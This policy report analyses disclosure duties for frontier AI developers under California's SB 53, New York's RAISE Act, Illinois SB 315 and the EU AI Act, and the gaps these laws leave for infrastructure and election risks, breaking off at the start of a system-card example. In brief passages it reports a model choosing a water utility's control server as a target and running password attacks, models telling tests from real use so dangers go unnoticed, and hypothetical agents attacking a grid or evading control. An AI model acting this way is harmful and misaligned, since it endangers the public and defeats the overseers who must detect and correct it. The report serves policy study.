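# Disclosure obligations for frontier AI developers and what they reveal about risks to infrastructure and democracy

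## What disclosure is meant to do, and the risks it concerns

Disclosure obligations for frontier AI developers legally require companies to reveal what they know about the dangers of their most capable AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program, analyse images and do much else. The laws identify such models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must now publish safety documents, send authorities confidential risk assessments and report certain incidents. California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus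 on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, and the European Union imposes disclosure duties through its AI Act.

SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own safety measures, but it requires them to put those measures in writing, follow them, and tell the public or the state what they find. Requiring disclosure only makes sense if developers know things that matter to other people and that those people cannot easily find out themselves.

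### What developers can see and others cannot

Part of the developer's advantage comes from testing. Before a release, staff and contractors test the model for dangerous abilities, and the results stay inside the company until it chooses or is required to share them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) collects several cases in which the public learned of a change in risk from a developer's own documents. For example, Google wrote in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks, and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. A water company preparing for such attacks could hardly have learned this without Google's disclosure.

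Developers also watch how people use their services. OpenAI opened an election operations centre on 29 October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, and Myers, in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, describes its staff examining ChatGPT prompts that software had flagged as attempts to create false texts or images about the vote. An election official sees a forged image once it is circulating. OpenAI may see the request that produced it. (A developer gives up much of this view if it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run.)

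Developers also use their own models internally, sometimes before release. Outsiders find this use even harder to observe because they have no product to test. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

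In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 major developers on how much of this they shared voluntarily. The developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. These scores predate the American laws, so they are best read as a baseline.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that spreads this fast, and that disclosure can never contain more than the developer has found out. For example, a developer does not know which of a utility's pumps are reachable from the internet, though the utility does, or ought to.

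### Two risks that fall on the public

A societal risk is one that the public bears, whether or not they use the model. This report focuses on two such risks, to infrastructure and to democracy. Infrastructure risk is the risk that AI disrupts services such as power, water, health, finance, communications and government systems, or helps someone else disrupt them.

One example is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an attacker's materials from a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, helped with the investigation, and its *AI in the Breach* found substantial evidence that the attacker had relied on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. Claude did most of the technical work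 and the GPT models mainly analysed data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, Claude identified a server connected to the utility's control systems as a promising target and then ran password-guessing attempts against it.

The attempts failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had compromised the operational systems or used new techniques. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the models sped up methods that were already public. The case is therefore evidence that AI helps attackers move faster from an office network towards the pumps, but not that it has disrupted a water supply. Later in 2026, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency warned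 that attackers were using AI-assisted malware against industrial controllers in energy, water and agriculture. Their advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, called this "an active threat".

A threat to democratic processes is the risk that AI distorts elections, public debate or citizens' access to reliable information, whether through people's use of it or through a model's own behaviour. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation, a covert effort to shift opinion by deception, aimed at Latin America. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles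 revile. At least one event took place, and a Polish outlet covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave the operation its highest rating so far, category 5 on a six-point scale, and noted that some of the operation's efforts concerned domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The rating needs some care because making fake material with AI was a minority of the operatives' workload. Much of what OpenAI learned came from memos they had written with ChatGPT for their superiors, and they took credit for events they had not caused.

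A model can also tilt public debate without anyone intending it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. In a mathematical model of a social network, small shifts like these grew as users influenced one another. This shows a possible mechanism, but not that any real electorate has moved.

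The same team examined "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok adds context to users' posts. Grok was more likely to add context that agreed with a post about abortion when the post was pro-life, and the researchers traced this slant to a single guideline that X had given the model. They could do so because X had published how the feature works, which gave outsiders something exact to test.

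The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, counts "disruptions of critical sectors" and "negative effects on democratic processes" among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. It also mentions a model's capacity to interfere with critical infrastructure, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty by itself, but Article 1, as reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also names democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects. California's law uses a narrower definition of catastrophic risk that does not mention elections.

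### Kinds of disclosure and who receives them

Developers and their employees disclose what they know in seven main forms. In the table, the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Recipient | Disclosure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework | The developer's rules for assessing and managing severe risks |
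| The public | System card | An account of one model's tests and safeguards, which can double as the "transparency report" under SB 53 |
| The public | Threat report | A voluntary account of misuse the developer has detected, such as hacking or influence operations |
| A regulator, in confidence | Model report | The risk assessment that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office before placing a model on the market |
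| A regulator, in confidence | Internal-use summary | A summary for OES of the risks from a developer's use of its own models |
| A regulator, in confidence | Incident report | Notice of a serious event, to OES in California or the AI Office in the EU |
| A regulator, in confidence | Whistleblower report | An employee's warning of danger or of a breach of the law |

No form of disclosure in this list is specifically for business customers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. They can read what the public reads, and the EU AI Act also requires developers to give information directly to companies further down the supply chain. This matters for infrastructure because a hospital or grid operator may well buy AI inside another firm's software and never deal with the developer.

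Bommasani and colleagues favour publication by default, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They make exceptions for details of a specific weakness, which should go first to those who can fix it, and for sensitive commercial information, which can go to a government that keeps it secure.

Confidentiality has a drawback, though, because what reaches other people depends on officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. OES or the Attorney General may also forward individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The provision mentions neither utilities nor local election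 offices. Presumably a state agency could pass a warning on to them, but the law does not require it to.

### From disclosure to action

A document on a website protects nobody by itself. Disclosure reduces risk only through a chain of events:

1. The developer finds something out.
2. It discloses what it found, accurately.
3. Someone able to act receives the disclosure and understands it.
4. That person or body acts.
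5. The developer changes its conduct, whether because of what the recipient did or because it expected scrutiny.

Disclosure serves its purpose only if a company's tests find the danger, the company reports it honestly, and people read the report. If any of these steps fails, publishing a report does about as much good as publishing nothing.

Developers may not detect every risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Misuse can also go unnoticed. After the Mexican intrusion, OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it was aware of the campaign and that the accounts involved had lost access. It added that the work its model had done, analysing and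 summarising large amounts of data, looks much like legitimate security work. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether it noticed the campaign before outsiders did. In the Russian case, OpenAI was partly lucky, because it would have learned much less if the operatives had written their own memos.

A warning can reach the right people quickly when a channel exists. Dragos published its account of the Monterrey intrusion on 6 May 2026, and the next day WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, relayed it to utilities in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Utilities could act on Dragos' advice to separate their office networks from their control systems and tighten their passwords and remote access. But Gambit had recovered the attacker's files roughly ten weeks earlier, and the public account came from security firms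 and included no mandatory disclosure by a developer.

OpenAI's report on the Russian operation was also voluntary. The company banned the accounts and shared information with authorities, so several of the steps from disclosure to response worked. For the Peruvian schools, the warning came only after the event had taken place and the politician had spoken. It is harder to tell whether disclosure leads developers to change anything beyond how they handle particular accounts.

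### From voluntary promises to law

Public reporting by AI companies began with voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration secured commitments from leading developers that called for public transparency reports, as did a parallel effort by the G7 countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also emphasized public transparency but provided for sharing more detail with trusted actors, including the developers' home governments. Later laws made a similar division between public and confidential documents.

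The promises changed what companies published. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They note that most risk management was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions turning parts of it into law.

Under voluntary reporting, the companies with the most to hide can decline to report, and a developer that publishes an alarming test result may hand an advantage to a rival that publishes nothing. California's legislature made a milder criticism in the findings that open SB 53. It said that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025 from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a way to write the voluntary commitments into law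 and put all large developers on a level footing.

Wiener's earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. The governor then asked a group of academics and policy experts to identify workable guardrails, and they published their final report on 17 June 2025. Two weeks later the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which cleared the way for a state bill. Wiener's July amendments drew on the experts' report. The amended bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the final act sends them to OES, which normally handles emergencies.

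### Legislating before the evidence is in

The experts' report is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by Bommasani and colleagues. Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and Jennifer Tour Chayes (University of California, Berkeley) led the group. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill, but set out an approach they call "trust but verify".

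The case for disclosure laws starts from what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma, which is that models improve faster than researchers can establish what harm they do. A government that acts early may lock in useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, the harm may come first, and some harms cannot be undone. The California Report proposes passing laws that produce evidence. A duty to disclose is a relatively light burden if the risk proves small, particularly as companies already generate much of the information for their own purposes, and it gives lawmakers evidence to act on if the risk proves large.

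Developers know their technology best, but letting them assess their own models and design their own safeguards requires trust. Bommasani and colleagues explain why trust is not enough by pointing to industries that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Independent checks might have exposed these distortions much sooner.

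The writers note that AI companies need not share those motives. The comparison is also limited because both examples come from industries where the hidden danger turned out to be real. They illustrate the harm secrecy can do but give little indication of how often a company's private worries prove well founded, which makes them a weaker guide to what will happen with AI. They are still a good argument for checking what companies say, because a regulator needs to identify false alarms as much as real ones.

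Verification in the California Report includes tests by people whom the developer does not pay, legal protection for those testers and for employees who speak up, and a system for reporting harm after release. The report also addresses the standard objections to disclosure. One is that an American law compelling a company to publish may violate its constitutional right to free speech, though courts are more likely to uphold a duty that covers factual, uncontroversial information and imposes no undue burden. Another is that disclosure becomes a substitute for safety, which critics call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues answer that publication lets journalists, researchers and governments press for change, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they receive. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on those groups having the time and skill to use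 the information.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking them. It protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and does not require an independent audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will have to rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, is more favourable. It treats the law as a first step that generates evidence, and points out that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining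 unauthorised access to databases, have now been documented. It still calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. By the time the report was published, one of its authors had moved to OES and Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, which gives them a direct stake in those changes.

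## Deciding who must disclose and which risks count

A disclosure law has to specify which developers must disclose and which risks they must cover. California, New York and Illinois define both in almost the same words. The EU covers more models and many more kinds of harm, including harm to elections, which the state laws leave out.

### The four regimes side by side

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a single regulatory template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with its own thresholds, then signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 that adopts California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed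 SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply with it. A developer that declines to sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
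|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Revenue that brings further duties | More than $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same as California | Same as California | None |
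| Risks | Catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as California | Same as California | Systemic risk: large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Authority | OES receives reports; the Attorney General sues | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General sues | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General sues | AI Office, within the European Commission |
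| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three states' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states differ mainly in deadlines, audits and enforcement. Large developers must register with Illinois from January 2027, as they must with New York, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives them until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* is therefore only partly right that developers should expect overlapping duties in the two states from the start of 2027.

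The gap in penalties is enormous. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% comes to $600 million, while the same company risks at most $1 million for each violation in California. The states also aim their main penalties at large developers only. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it does none of this, the Attorney General has no penalty to seek under these clauses. (Other laws might apply, and California's whistleblower rules carry remedies of their own.)

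### Working out whether a law covers a model

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. Few developers publish their total, but anyone can estimate it for a standard language model from two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is the count of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the model afterwards takes about four more:

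operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. Meta's revenue doesn't change this result, because the states' revenue test matters only for a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶.

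Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is above both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that training it took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This outside estimate could be well off, but it would have to be at least four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the American threshold. Both models came out before the EU's rules began, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply with them.

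A developer near the threshold needs to know which computing counts towards it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. New York and Illinois do the same. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which can be considerable when one model writes the examples that another learns from.

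Under the state definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run for which it intends to use enough computing power, not when the run ends. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably outside California's and New York's definitions, since the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The Illinois wording is less explicit. The National Law Review recommends that companies write a coverage memorandum setting out their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. That seems wise even for a company that expects to fall outside the law, because its next training run could put it over the threshold.

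New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York universities.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, a power that none of the state laws gives an official.

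### Developers and models that fall outside

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford. A start-up with no sales may raise billions of dollars from investors and spend them on training, yet it would not count as a large frontier developer because investment is not revenue. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the duties reach fast-growing companies late. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would first owe a safety framework in 2028.

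The gap is widest for a low-revenue company that uses its model only internally. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, and only large developers must submit summaries of internal-use risks to the state. A start-up that trained a very capable model and used it only to build the next one would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements, but it would not have to publish anything.

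Many more models escape the rules because their training used too little computation. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in December 2024, was comparable to leading closed models of the time, according to its developer. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

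Every law's safety rules cover open-weight models that are big enough, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a capable open model may be too small to be covered. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. An attacker who wants an ability that a frontier developer has disclosed and restricted may only have to wait for an open model that has it without disclosure or restrictions. A water utility can therefore also use a frontier developer's report to anticipate what less regulated models will soon be able to do.

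The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to cover some of these followers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it applied to models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final text, in a bill the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, has no such clause. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and developers usually distill models to avoid training on that scale.

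In their findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, the act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Its whistleblower chapter goes further by protecting certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers from a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

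Lowering the threshold would have its own drawback. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold that covers too many models puts unnecessary rules on relatively benign ones. Any fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass 10²⁶, and as training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous models may stay below it.

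California has a procedure for dealing with this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act's heavier duties are aimed at what it calls "well-resourced" developers, so the department could propose a test based on spending or investment. It must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, which is difficult with the present ones, as Grok 3 illustrates. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, which should help, although the lists will not show which developers failed to register when they should have.

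### What California counts as a catastrophe

A company above both thresholds then has to work out which dangers it must assess. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so what follows applies to all three states. (New York's earlier version had set the bar at 100 people.)

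The harm has to arise from a single incident, but the act does not say where one incident ends and the next begins. Thirty intrusions at thirty utilities, each causing $50 million in damage, would pass the threshold only if a court treated them as one incident causing $1.5 billion in damage.

In addition, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
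- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes information from a model if people could find it in much the same form somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

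The exclusion for public information is narrower than it looks. In the Monterrey intrusion, the AI models sped up methods that were already public. The exclusion may apply when a model merely explains such methods, but it should not protect the developer when a model uses them to break into a system by itself, because the model has then done more than output information.

SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to disclose, making false statements or departing from its own framework, but not for carelessly causing a catastrophe. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* therefore somewhat overstates the law's effect when it argues that the catastrophic-risk standard turns abstract debates into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The definition of catastrophic risk is specific enough to test against cases, however, which partly supports the paper's argument.

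### Four cases under the state definition

Suppose someone tells an AI agent built on a frontier model to break into companies and make money, then leaves it running. The agent gets into a grid operator's control system and causes a blackout across several states. This can qualify because it is a cyberattack that nobody supervised, even though a human started the agent. If the agent had also escaped its user's control, it would meet the condition about evading control as well.

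Whether it qualifies depends on the damage. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost production and wages, but the act counts only damage to, or loss of, property. Property may be intangible, though a fall in the value of shares does not count, and the act leaves it unclear whether lost sales would. Suppose the blackout costs the economy $3 billion, of which $400 million is spoiled goods and broken equipment. On a strict reading, it misses the financial threshold and would qualify only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. A developer cannot know in advance whether a future blackout would meet the definition, so the cautious course is to treat any autonomous attack on a grid as within it.

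Now suppose that human hackers carry out the same attack. They use the same model to find the flaws and write the malicious code, but they choose the targets and approve each step. The attack causes the same blackouts and deaths, but it falls outside the cyberattack pathway because humans supervised the model throughout.

The act's reference to a model that evades its developer's control is a weak basis for covering this incident. The hackers may have tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, but then it was a user who defeated the safeguards, and the model was doing what that user wanted.

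The act's definition covers a model that gives expert-level help to a human building a biological weapon, but not one that gives equally expert help to a human attacking a power grid. Yet the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic dangers that prompted the law, without mentioning human oversight. The act requires courts to construe it liberally, but a court could hardly ignore the words about human oversight in the text.

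A developer that finds its model greatly helps human hackers but cannot finish an attack alone therefore has no clear duty under the state laws to publish that finding. In practice the tests overlap, since a model that can find flaws under direction is closer to exploiting them without it, and developers often report both. Real attacks may also fall between the two. In Monterrey a human ran the campaign, but Claude picked out the server connected to the control systems. The act does not say how much supervision is "meaningful", so developers will have to decide until a court rules on it.

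Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a frontier model to run thousands of fake personas and forge documents, and the campaign shifts a close national election. Nobody dies and no property is lost, so the campaign causes none of the harms that the act counts. Deceiving voters is not among the listed kinds of conduct either. The list includes theft by false pretense, but that does not apply because a vote is not property. Even if riots followed and killed more than 50 people, the model would not have done any of the listed things. An autonomous cyberattack on a voter registration database comes closer because it is a listed kind of conduct, but it would be unlikely to do a billion dollars of property damage.

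Finally, the definition does not cover an AI assistant that, without anyone intending it, describes one party's policies a little more favourably than another's in millions of conversations. This involves no attack, no single incident and no conduct that would be a crime. The ban on false statements does not cover a developer's false claim of political neutrality either, because it applies only to claims about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework. Such a claim is a matter for other laws.

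A developer can still write about elections in its safety framework. But SB 53 defines the framework as the developer's protocols for catastrophic risks, so it is doubtful whether the Attorney General could enforce a promise about elections that appeared in the same document.

### The same cases in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, but the Act sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. Recital 110 in the preamble gives examples involving critical sectors and democratic processes. Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory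 must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Both blackout attacks fit the Code's description of cyber offence, whether or not a human supervised the model. That description covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, and making such attacks easier for malicious people. The unsupervised agent's attack may also count as loss of control. A signatory cannot exclude the human-directed attack on the grounds that it might cause only $400 million in property damage.

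The covert election campaign fits harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations. Recital 110 supports this reading. It is harder to establish whether the risk comes from the capabilities of an advanced model. If the operatives could have written the same posts with a much weaker model, a developer can argue that its frontier model added little. That argument would have some force in the Russian operation, where AI fakes were only a minority of the work. A model that could hold thousands of tailored conversations with individual voters would be a much clearer case of risk from advanced capabilities.

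The slanted assistant is the hardest case to classify. An accidental slant is not obviously "strategic", so it may fall outside harmful manipulation. If a company deliberately told its model to favour a party, the case for harmful manipulation would be strong. Appendix 1 also gives signatories a broader list of risks to consider, including risks to democratic processes, which could cover an accidental slant. But a small model can slant its answers just as a large one can, which makes it harder to call the risk specific to advanced capabilities. Wide use might make the slant count, since reach is part of the EU's definition. The developer makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can question it.

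### How far the list should reach

The wording of Appendix 1 came out of a dispute. The Code's third draft, from March 2025, required signatories to assess the four named risks but made it optional to consider a longer list, which included risks to democracy and fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested to the Commission that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew from the drafting. Technology companies, by contrast, complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to use the broader list to search for others.

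The case for a narrow definition rests partly on what testers can measure. They can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and another laboratory can check the results. Nobody has a comparably good test for whether a model will change an election. A duty to assess that risk could produce vague reassurance and take skilled people away from dangers they can measure. The American free-speech objection to compulsory disclosure is also stronger for electoral risks, because almost any account of a model's political slant would be controversial. Defenders of a narrow code can add that the EU's Digital Services Act already regulates electoral risks on large online platforms.

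Those who want a wide definition reply that a threshold of deaths and property damage excludes harm to democracy, however severe, because deception can decide an election without killing anyone or destroying property. A law limited to extreme physical and financial harm also gives developers no reason to look for patterns in election-related prompts or to report them.

The lack of good tests only partly justifies a narrow list of risks. Bommasani and colleagues favour disclosure laws because they produce evidence where it is scarce, and evidence about political influence is scarcer than evidence about cyberattacks. It would therefore be odd to exclude a risk because nobody has studied it enough. Developers could be asked how many influence operations they have removed and how they test for slant, but they should not have to certify that their models pose no danger to democracy, which they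 cannot know. Disclosure about the human-directed blackout need not be limited in this way, because its harm is as measurable as that of the autonomous attack. The states appear to have omitted it only because of how they worded the cyberattack pathway.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in other states that resemble California's act. If those states also copy California's definition of catastrophic risk, their laws will have the same omissions. California's yearly review is unlikely to correct these omissions, because the act calls for the Department of Technology to reconsider which models and developers the law covers, but not what counts as catastrophic risk. By contrast, New York's officials must report every year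 from 2028 on developments relevant to their state's act and may recommend changes to any part of it. Illinois will require a similar report from 2029.

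## Preparing and reading release documents and internal-use summaries

A large frontier developer writes its safety framework first, because its later documents mostly report on whether it kept the commitments in that framework. It then publishes a system card with each new model, and also gives the AI Office a model report if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. About every three months, it sends California a summary of the risks from using its own models internally. How much readers learn from these documents depends heavily on the framework, which the developer writes and can later revise.

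### The safety framework

In SB 53 the California Legislature listed ten topics that a safety framework has to cover. Grouped by purpose, they are:

- Finding dangers: the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and how it tests for them; its use of outside assessors; and its use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice.
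- Responding to dangers: the safeguards it applies after testing; its review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company; its security for unreleased model weights; its response to critical safety incidents; and its management of risks from internal use.
- Keeping the framework working: the internal governance that makes staff follow it, and the rules for updating it, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new release document.

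For each topic, the act requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum standard. On outside assessors, for example, a developer could write that it may consult experts where appropriate, or it could promise a named institute four weeks with every model before release. Both describe an approach, so both would presumably comply. The promise is far more useful to outsiders, who could check whether the institute got its four weeks, but it is also riskier for the developer, because breaking it could bring a penalty. Cautious developers therefore have a reason to keep their wording vague.

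The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable, divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. That forecast could help a grid operator plan its defences, but the public may see only a summary of the framework that contains it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval.

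METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has released a sample framework with example wording and blank sections, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. The sample would save time on a first draft, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with the rules and does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The system card

The transparency report that SB 53 requires, which can be part of the system card, is due no later than the moment a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. (Lending a model to outsiders mainly so that they can test it does not count.) Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to give seven basic items:

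1. its website;
2. a way for people to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions on its use.

Only the restrictions are likely to be relevant to societal risk. For example, if a developer forbids political impersonation, an election official who finds a fake speech attributed to a candidate knows that the company should treat it as misuse. The second item gives the official an address to write to.

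Large developers must add four summaries. These cover the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. The following invented text addresses all four:

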